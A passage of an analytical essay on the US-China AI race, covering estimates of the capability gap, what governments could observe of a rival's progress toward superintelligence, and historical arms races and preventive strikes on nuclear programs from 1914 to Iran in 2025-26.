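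DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 for GPT-5.5, but when nearly every model scores close to 100, the test can't show which is better. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, which should ease suspicion that an American agency wanted to find an American lead, and developers can't prepare for private tests.

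Later estimates mostly stay in this range. *China's AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours) estimates a lag of about six and a half months. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The opinion article in The Cipher Brief says the gap has narrowed to two or three months but gives no source.

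### Open models and Chinese models

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a different measure from China's lag behind the United States. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, while the developer of a closed model controls access to it. People often confuse the two lags because most of China's leading AI companies release their best models openly, but China also has closed models, and OpenAI has released open ones. Although both models in the UK AISI study are Chinese, the study compares open models with closed ones. In the Arena ratings that Stanford HAI used, the best Chinese model was ten points above the best open model.

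Epoch AI also finds that open models have trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would normally take about seven months to gain. The two figures can differ because the best closed models improve in jumps. The lag in months measures how long ago a closed model reached the same score, so when a new closed model comes out far ahead of everything else, the gap in points widens at once but the lag hardly changes. A government that tracked only the lag in months could miss the kind of jump it was most worried about.

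UK AISI has a similar reservation. It found that open models' lag behind closed models in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025. Two closed American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. The institute does not claim to know whether open models will repeat those jumps, and it rules out conclusions about other abilities.

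### Six days in July

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 had ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's ranking, and it cost 40 percent less than Opus. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The headline of Flanders-China's account of the report, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

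On July 23 the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models managed this with 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 with none. The institutes called these results preliminary because their overall score for Kimi K3 came from a single set of tests.

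Both assessments can be right. The two countries are nearly level at much ordinary work. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models each build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly (published in Spanish as El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias*, 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 cost $11.91. The United States still had a clear lead in hacking.

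Hacking matters more to the argument about war, because a state might use it to disable a rival's forces without destroying them. But the simulated network had no defenders and no alarms, so these results don't show that American AI could get into a well-guarded Chinese military system. In July, then, neither country could be sure of a usable advantage over the other's armed forces, which is enough for parity as defined here. An official in Beijing or Washington who followed the news that week could still have concluded either that the American lead had vanished or that it was intact.

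### Chips, electricity, investment and use

The United States has a much larger lead in resources than in models. The country has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's major companies. Private investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Heffernan notes that Chinese government investment funds complicate that comparison.

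China has an advantage in electricity. It adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, according to The Cipher Brief. This doesn't help much while China is short of chips, but if it could make or buy enough of them, it could probably power them sooner than the United States could.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, which suggests it could put advanced AI to work in its factories quickly. But American companies earn far more from AI. China's six leading AI companies together bring in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports, and ByteDance's chatbot has 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. Some American companies now use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase, according to El Financiero. It also reports that Polsia,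 a San Francisco startup, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to a model from Shanghai, though its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

Which of these measures matters depends on how a country would gain a decisive advantage. If the way to gain it were to reach superintelligence first, chips would matter most, and the United States is well ahead in chips. Factories and power stations would matter more if the advantage came from spreading AI through industry and the armed forces, and China would then be in a strong position.

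The United States has a sixteenfold advantage over China in computing power but a lead of only six or seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains this by comparing Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and meets less wind. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, read American researchers' blog posts and sometimes benefit from spying. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Heffernan reports a similar calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which found that the difference in computing power alone would imply a lead of about 13 months.

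The present near-equality therefore depends partly on what American companies choose to release. ChinaTalk expects that if these companies held new models back for six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the true gap would stay about the same or might even widen. During an intelligence explosion, an American company might have good reasons to release nothing, and its lead could then grow without showing up in any public test. If progress sped up tenfold, as Aschenbrenner supposes, even the present lead would equal more than five years of ordinary military progress.

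### What a rival could observe

A government that wanted to know whether its rival was moving from AGI to superintelligence would probably start with satellite images of data centers, power lines and cooling equipment. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that energy use could help verify AI development. An analyst can use a site's power supply to estimate how many chips it has, and so the most computing it could do. But a company can switch those chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model without changing how the building looks from above.

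Chip purchases have a similar weakness, and the buyer may keep the chips somewhere else. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained its model partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Whether or not they are true, a complete count of the chips inside China would not show how much computing power Chinese companies can use.

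Published test results are better evidence of ability, but developers decide what to publish. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. Developers seeking investment have a reason to exaggerate, and a government that wanted to hide its progress would have a reason to publish low scores or none. Stolen documents could reveal the real scores, along with plans and training methods.

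Unusual results in science or hacking would be harder to fake. Governments could tell that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had improved sharply in April 2026 because UK AISI could test both. A state that kept its best model secret and used it to break into foreign networks would be found out only if the victims noticed and worked out who was responsible. A flood of mathematical proofs or new materials would also be hard to explain without very capable AI, but the AI's owner could keep these secret too. By the time a rival sees a new weapon or a run of discoveries, the AI that made them possible has existed for some time.

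There may also be no single moment to detect. Oscar Delaney points out in the IAPS paper that even the start of self-improvement is gradual, because AI takes over research bit by bit. A country could enlarge its data centers and training runs in steps so small that none would prompt a rival to intervene. In his view, supremacy depends on the gap in capability between the two countries, and neither would gain it just by reaching superintelligence a week earlier.

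### What stays hidden

Better algorithms are the hardest kind of progress to see. The Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times the computing power is worth about 13 months. If each doubling is worth the same, a discovery that made training four times as efficient would be worth roughly six and a half months, which is the whole of the present gap. Such a discovery might consist of a few pages of code. If China made one and kept it secret, it could draw level without buying any more chips. A secret American discovery of the same size could double the lead.

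Outsiders also can't see models that a company has built but not released. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, participants noted that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 appeared only two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on one index. But Anthropic was already using Mythos internally in February, when it released Opus 4.6, and one comment estimated that this alone made the true gap about six months. Forum comments are weak evidence about what Anthropic had at the time, but the reasoning is sound and applies to China too, since a Chinese company could also hold a model back.

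The most important hidden fact may be how much of a laboratory's research its own AI is doing. An intelligence explosion would begin with AI doing this research on computers the laboratory already had, and the laboratory would not have to show outsiders anything, at least until it released its next model.

### Why the tests leave doubt

Even with full access, the people who build and test these systems have trouble measuring how capable they are. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used tests, which found that between 2 and 42 percent of their questions were invalid. A model can lose points on such questions for giving a correct answer.

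Scores also depend on the instructions, supporting software and amount of computing that evaluators give a model. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a common test of programming, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for these reasons. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. A rival that stole a model and ran it with worse software could underestimate it by much more.

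Even an accurate result can be hard to interpret. When a model gets stuck partway through a simulated attack, UK AISI can't tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Averages can also mislead. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. An attacker with time to try repeatedly would care more about that one success.

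A laboratory that knew exactly how much of its research AI was doing could still misjudge how close it was to an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI does a quarter of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed, one step after another. The research then goes only about 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed, and 90 percent to make it ten times as fast. Real research is messier, but the arithmetic suggests that most of the acceleration could come near the end, when people do very little of the work. A rival that waited for progress to speed up before becoming alarmed might then have little time left.

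### False alarms and missed transitions

A government can wrongly believe that its rival is reaching superintelligence, or fail to notice when it is. Without better evidence, the government can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 5 percent chance that its rival has begun the transition. The rival's researchers then suddenly stop publishing, which would happen in 90 percent of transitions and 10 percent of ordinary periods. The government should raise its estimate to about 32 percent. If it assumed that the transition had begun, it would be wrong about two times out of three, but 32 percent is above the 23 percent at which a state attacked in the earlier worked example. If it waited for a rarer sign, which appeared in half of all transitions and only 1 percent of ordinary periods, it could be about 72 percent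 sure on seeing it, but it would miss the other half of transitions.

A false alarm about a rival's progress encourages both arming and attack. If the alarmed government starts a crash program, its rival sees the program and speeds up, and each then has real evidence that the other is racing, even though the race began by mistake. If the alarmed government attacks instead, it may start a war with a country that was years away from superintelligence.

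A government that misses a rival's transition doesn't arm in time and at first has no reason to attack, so the rival may gain a decisive advantage without a war. If the government finds out halfway through, it has less time to bargain and may be tempted to use its forces in a hurry. Fear of missing a transition can also do harm when none is under way, because a government that doesn't trust itself to notice in time will race early and act on weaker evidence, which makes false alarms more likely.

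### Ambiguity or competition

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage give different explanations of why the years before AGI are dangerous. Kreps attributes the danger to ambiguity and compares these years to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI could eventually make such crises safer. Governments might use it to forecast how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a threat, and rivals whose forecasts agreed would be less likely to misread each other. Reaching that point sooner would shorten the period of uncertainty.

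Brundage, who expects unrestrained competition to cause a crisis, thinks speed makes the danger worse. Companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. He observes that developers who once held finished models back for many months now describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks. Governments would have to hurry too, because AI could change the situation within weeks or months. The Cold War superpowers eventually found ways to live with nuclear weapons, but they had years to develop their ideas and set up channels for talking to each other.

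Part of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A faster program could spare the world a decade of uncertainty if AGI is 20 years off, but only months if it is two years off. In the second case, going faster also uses up time that governments need for precautions.

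Kreps's proposal also needs rivals to let each other see what they are doing. She admits that this is a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may fall behind. She also admits that China might prefer secrecy. The collection's editors think the answer depends largely on whether competition makes such openness less likely. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Brundage. The leading developers disclose less than they used to, and Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to be difficult for years are now mastered by models within months. This rapid progress itself creates ambiguity, because AI improves faster than anyone can build new ways to measure it.

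Kreps still has a point. The British and American institutes were able to test Kimi K3 within a week of its release because Moonshot had made the model available, and their published results corrected an exaggerated belief about the gap. More openness of this kind would reduce false alarms without requiring anyone to develop AI faster.

### Would spies keep rivals informed?

In the IAPS paper, Delaney is more optimistic. He expects the transition to take months or years, because AI has so far improved fairly steadily, and he thinks Chinese intelligence would notice in time to respond. A much more sudden transition could take China by surprise, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.

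Spies could probably get into the leading AI companies. Brundage cites reports that a hacker stole secrets from OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole secrets from Google in 2024. He also cites experts at RAND who think the leading companies are years away from being able to stop the most capable states. A state that stole a complete model could learn much more by testing it than by reading about it. The theft would also narrow the gap between the two powers, although Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even with the same models.

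But espionage is more useful for learning about the present than for predicting the future. Delaney concedes that a country could follow its rival's progress accurately and still misjudge what a new technology will do. A spy also can't learn from stolen files what the developers don't know themselves. A stolen model is out of date from the day of the theft, and it would fall behind quickly if progress were accelerating.

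Spies may be more useful for preventing false alarms. An agent inside a company could report that a frightening new data center was mostly answering customers' questions, or that the researchers were stuck. But the agent could lose access, since companies are likely to tighten security as their models become more dangerous. A government that suddenly lost its sources would have to work out why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he concluded correctly that the Americans were working on a bomb. An AI laboratory that goes quiet may have made a breakthrough, or it may only be protecting its trade secrets.

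## What past arms races and preventive attacks show

Governments have repeatedly misjudged their rivals' strength in battleships, armies and atomic bombs. Scholars have counted how often such rivalries ended in war, and archives record what some leaders thought when they considered attacking.

### Do arms races end in war?

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. For each dispute, he estimated how fast the two sides' armed forces had been growing and multiplied the two rates, so that the result was high only if both had armed quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least a warning sign of war and might help to cause it.

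Critics objected that he had split the world wars into many separate pairs of enemies, so that two wars supplied most of his evidence. His index could also be high when only one side was arming. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the coding and examined 86 disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Of the 12 that followed a mutual buildup, 3 became wars (25 percent), compared with 10 of the other 74 (about 14 percent). Diehl saw no real relationship. But with only 12 disputes in the first group, one more war would have raised its rate to 33 percent, and one fewer would have lowered it to 17 percent.

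Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining the critics' measures of arms races with different sets of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant every time, and leaving out the contested world war pairs changed little. In one test, on 257 disputes between major powers, those that followed an arms race were roughly three times as likely to become wars, though most still did not. But rivals in an arms race may have several disputes, and if each of three carried an independent 25 percent chance of war, the chance that at least one would end in war would be about 58 percent.

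All these studies started with disputes, so they left out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Mutual hostility might cause both the arming and the fighting, so the study also used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into a war as separate processes. The result held, but no dataset measures hostility well enough to rule out this explanation.

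*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the work to smaller countries and found that mutual buildups made war more likely between two major states or two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor one. Among major states, the pattern disappeared after the Second World War. Nuclear deterrence could explain this, but so could a shortage of data. Major powers have hardly fought each other directly since 1945, except in Korea, so no statistical study could show much about what makes them fight.

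*Military Spending and War*, a working paper by Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), covered 161 countries over 75 years and found that increases in military spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the following two or three years. A 12 percent increase was associated with a 2 percent fall, relative to the average, in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. However, most of the conflicts were civil wars, and the effect came mainly from those. In a separate analysis of pairs of countries, higher joint spending had no significant effect on direct conflict between them. It reduced conflict only under a broader definition that included helping each other's enemies, and that analysis had only 61 conflicts. Spending can also rise without an arms race, so these results contradict Sample or Gibler and colleagues less than they first appear to.

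### Races that began with a mistake

The American atomic bomb program shows that a government can enter an arms race only because it expects a rival to build a weapon. Scientists who had fled Europe warned Washington in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States started a huge program partly to build one first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team concluded from papers captured in Strasbourg that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American program continued.

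The same fear led to attacks. British commandos failed to reach a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant in November 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water in 1944. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so they had much less to lose by attacking than they would have had in peacetime.

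Many Americans made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. They believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The discovery calmed fears of a surprise attack, but Kennedy's government still built about a thousand new missiles. When a country overestimates a rival's progress, the correction may therefore come too late to stop a race, because by then programs have budgets and supporters.

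### Parity and overtaking

Balance-of-power theory holds that equality keeps the peace, because neither side can expect an easy victory. Power-transition theory holds instead that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the strongest state. While one state is clearly stronger, it can usually get its way without fighting, and weaker states do not dare to challenge it.

A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared pairs of leading powers in periods of about twenty years between 1860 and 1975, measuring power by national output. Five of their 20 observations involved war, and all five were among the ten in which the two powers were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other. In the observations where the powers were roughly equal but neither was overtaking the other, there was no war.

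If overtaking had nothing to do with war, the chance of all five wars falling among those ten observations would be less than 2 percent. This figure overstates the evidence, because several of the observations come from the same world wars and so are not independent. Half of the overtakings were peaceful, too. The finding is still relevant to AI, because it suggests that two equal powers are in most danger when they expect their equality to end.

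Other studies disagree about whether parity makes war less likely. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found in 1972 that in the nineteenth century major powers fought less when power was spread evenly among them, but in the twentieth they fought less when it was concentrated. Bremer's "Dangerous Dyads" (1992) looked at all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely when one was much stronger than the other, though sharing a border affected the likelihood of war considerably more. On balance, this evidence counts against the idea that parity is safe in itself, but it comes mostly from a world without nuclear weapons, where a much stronger state could expect to conquer a weaker one.

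### How often states strike first

Preemptive wars are rare. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classified only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. He argued that the political damage from striking first often outweighs the military advantage. A leader who fires first takes the blame and gives up any chance that the crisis will end peacefully.

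This is good evidence against the belief that military alerts routinely cause wars, but weaker evidence that alerts are safe, because Reiter counted wars and not crises. Even if preemption started a war in only one of every hundred severe crises, it would still be dangerous when a single war could destroy both countries.

Preventive motives appear more often. Researchers count 19 to 33 percent of 79 major wars since Napoleon as either preventive or preemptive, depending on their coding rules. The range is wide because researchers have to judge leaders' real motives, and leaders nearly always claim self-defense.

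Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, studied preventive war without judging motives. They built a statistical model to predict each state's future power, then tested whether other states attacked those whose prospects were improving. As a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it. Because the model predicts from past data, it would capture growth in population or industry but probably not a sudden discovery.

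Sudden discoveries may be the greater danger. In the game model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), unlikely but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. Superintelligence would be such a shift for a government that considered it improbable. The paper's data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 support a different result of the model, that war is more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debt, so the finding about extreme shifts remains theoretical.

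### The naval race and the war of 1914

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge Britain's. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete. Britain had more of those earlier battleships than any other country, so it lost much of its lead and Germany had a chance to catch up.

The German naval program was largely public, since laws passed by parliament set the number of ships. But in 1909 British officials feared that Germany was secretly ordering guns, turrets and armor in advance, which would let it finish ships ahead of the published timetable. Hulls in a shipyard were easy to count, but the count didn't show how many parts were stored in warehouses. The British government had been arguing over whether to build four battleships or six that year, and it ordered eight. Germany never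 sped up construction as much as Britain had feared.

Britain considered a preventive attack only briefly. Admiral John Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy destroy the German fleet in port, as it had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807, and the king thought he must be mad. The German fleet was still too weak to defeat the Royal Navy, but an attack could have started a war across Europe. Britain also had the better option of building more ships than Germany, which it could afford to do. By 1912 Germany was shifting money back to its army, and Britain had kept its naval lead without fighting.

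Germany's fear of Russia ended differently. Russia was enlarging its army and using French loans to build railways toward the German border. German generals expected the program to be largely complete by 1917. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight while it still had a reasonable chance of winning. Russia and France could hit back at once, but many German leaders expected to defeat them.

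Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that this pattern is general. In his theory, the states that start major wars are strong ones that expect a deep and unavoidable decline. If there are several great powers, a declining state will attack only if it is much stronger than each of the others, because it may have to fight them all. If there are only two, a declining state may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival. Levy treats Copeland's theory as one of several in which preventive logic is central, and notes that on this path to war, power matters more than the particular dispute.

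Only the United States and China are close to the front in AI, which would put two near-equal powers in the more dangerous of Copeland's two situations. But he mostly studied wars and severe crises, so we learn little from his cases about declines that passed quietly. Britain accepted being overtaken by the United States around 1900. The Soviet Union lost its position as a superpower between 1989 and 1991 without attacking anyone to save it, although it had thousands of nuclear weapons. Historians also disagree about the causes of the war in 1914. Austria's quarrel with Serbia started the crisis, and Russia's mobilization sped it up. Fear of decline probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, but it had existed for years without causing one.

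### Attacks on nuclear programs

The closest precedent for bombing an AI project is bombing a nuclear one. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Sarah Kreps later wrote about ambiguity in the AGI race.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another, or seriously consider it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the target's government was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign policies differed. They found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. States that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to accept serious consequences. Another team reran the original code in 2020 and obtained the same estimate for violent conflict, which confirms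 the calculation but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars that had started for other reasons. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, but did little damage. Iraq hit Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr several times from 1984. Only Israel's raids on Osirak in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007 came without warning. Each country's nuclear program depended mainly on one building, and neither Iraq nor Syria was about to have a bomb.

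Governments often planned attacks they did not carry out. In 1967 Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's facilities. Its defense secretary, William Perry, later said the country had been "prepared to risk a war", but the two sides reached an agreement.

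These cases are hard to reconcile with the statistical finding that costs do not deter attacks. Fuhrmann himself writes that high military costs helped dissuade Washington from bombing China and North Korea. Part of the explanation may be that the statistics count serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks. A government may consider attacking because it is frightened by a great threat, then decide against it because of the high costs. The risk of war over AI depends on whether governments go through with an attack they have considered.

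### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and expected to lose it. Its officials knew little about the Soviet program, which was spread across a closed country. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, and a CIA report completed three weeks later still gave the old estimate.

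Marc Trachtenberg showed in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) that American officials took preventive war much more seriously than historians had assumed. Some of the debate was public. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, called for a war to compel peace, and President Truman's government disowned the speech. Soon afterward, the air force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week.

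Power shifted toward the Soviet Union in stages. NSC 68, the policy review that Truman received in April 1950, predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to do serious damage to the United States in a surprise attack. The review rejected preventive war, partly because most Americans would find it repugnant. It also argued that bombing alone would not make Moscow surrender. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff had found that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not win the war. Even before it could strike American cities, the Soviet Union could retaliate by sending its army into western Europe.

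Truman chose to arm, ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, and military spending more than tripled after the Korean War began. In 1953, doubts about the endless cost of deterrence led Eisenhower to wonder whether starting a war might be a duty, but he had rejected the idea by the end of 1954. That year he asked senior officers what anyone would do with a ruined region stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons, and an attack became more dangerous with each year that passed.

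The case supports the claim that fear of a coming shift in power makes governments race, but counts against the claim that it makes them attack. The United States had a hostile rival, a large advantage and several years of warning, and it still did not attack. However, Trachtenberg's evidence shows that this restraint depended on presidents who overruled some of their own officers, and on an early arsenal too small to be relied on for a quick victory.

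### China's program, 1963 and 1964

Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb much more than most of his officials did. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate over whether to prevent it in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000–01). In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help stop China from getting the bomb, or would at least accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. Fuhrmann lists tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs among the options Washington considered.

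American satellites and spy planes could photograph China's nuclear sites, but analysts misread what they saw. They thought China would use plutonium, and had seen no evidence that it had enough for an early test. In August 1964 they recognized the test site at Lop Nur but still judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. China exploded a bomb on October 16, using enriched uranium from a plant whose progress the Americans had underestimated.

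Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, had already decided against an unprovoked attack. He and his advisers agreed on this at a meeting on September 15, 1964, seven weeks before the presidential election. A State Department study had concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the military balance much, because the American arsenal would remain overwhelmingly stronger. China couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it could cause trouble in Taiwan, Korea and Southeast Asia. The planners also doubted that they knew where all the facilities were, so bombing might only delay the program.

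Here the expected shift in power was too small to justify a war. A few bombs would make China harder to attack but would not let it dictate terms to the United States. People who fear superintelligence expect a much larger shift, so Johnson's decision is a limited guide to what a government with that expectation would do.

Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking the same program. China had by then tested nuclear weapons but had few ways to deliver them. After border fighting in March 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The American government let Moscow know it was opposed. China prepared for war, agreed to talks, and kept its bombs. Moscow may have meant the threat mainly as pressure, but the episode shows a much stronger nuclear power holding back from attacking a weak one, even after the border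 fighting had killed some of its soldiers.

### The strikes on Iran

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders, and killed several of its nuclear scientists. On June 22, American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a complex in Isfahan. A ceasefire took hold two days later.

Iran's nuclear program was unusually visible. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its declared sites and estimated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. The disagreement was about whether Iran's leaders would decide to use the uranium for a weapon, which the inspections did not settle. The American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel said that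 it could build one within months.

Iran could retaliate, but less effectively than before. Israel had badly weakened Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah in 2024 and had damaged Iranian air defenses that October. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing around 30 people, and also fired some at an American base in Qatar. Fuhrmann had argued years earlier that Iran would be a harder target than Iraq or Syria because it had many facilities, including one near Qom, now known as Fordow. The attackers went ahead anyway, at a time when they could expect retaliation to do unusually little harm.

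American estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. The attack also made the program harder to monitor, because Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for the enriched uranium. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much larger campaign with aims beyond the nuclear program, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck at Gulf states and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, which was one of the consequences Fuhrmann had said American officials would have to consider. A ceasefire began in April.

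The strikes on Iran show that modern governments still attack a rival's technology before it is finished. They also suggest that one attack may lead to another, because a damaged program can recover and a government that has struck once has shown it will accept the consequences. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its attackers controlled its airspace within days.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

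These cases resemble an AI race most closely in that governments did not know how far their rivals had progressed. Americans thought Germany was close to building a bomb when it was not, and they expected the first Soviet and Chinese tests to come later than they did. The British could count German ships but not the parts for the next ones. Governments would have the same difficulty if a rival's progress in AI were hidden.

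The United States and China also meet most of the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps associate with attacks. They fought each other in Korea, their foreign policies conflict, and China is authoritarian. But those conditions describe attacks on much weaker states, so they may not apply to AI. Fuhrmann records only one strike at a nuclear facility in a nuclear-armed state, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles missed, and American-led forces were already bombing Iraq.

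Governments choose targets that they think they can hit without ruinous retaliation. Because of this selection effect, past attacks are better evidence about weak targets than about strong ones. The data also omit any case in which fear of retaliation kept a government from even discussing an attack on a strong rival. Finding that retaliation rarely deterred attackers in the remaining cases would therefore be weak evidence about whether it would deter an attack on American or Chinese data centers. Secrecy could bias the record in the other direction, because some governments have never opened their archives and may have come closer to attacking than is publicly known.

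Nuclear programs were also easier to delay. Israel could set Iraq back by destroying one reactor, but an AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places. An attacker that expected to gain only a few months would have less reason to accept the risk, unless it thought those months would decide the race.

Leaders in past cases also usually feared smaller losses. A Soviet or Chinese bomb would limit what the United States could do, but American forces could still retaliate. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy its nuclear deterrent would fear a greater loss than Truman or Johnson did. It might also have only months to decide, while the debate over the Soviet bomb lasted nine years and gave American leaders time to get used to it.

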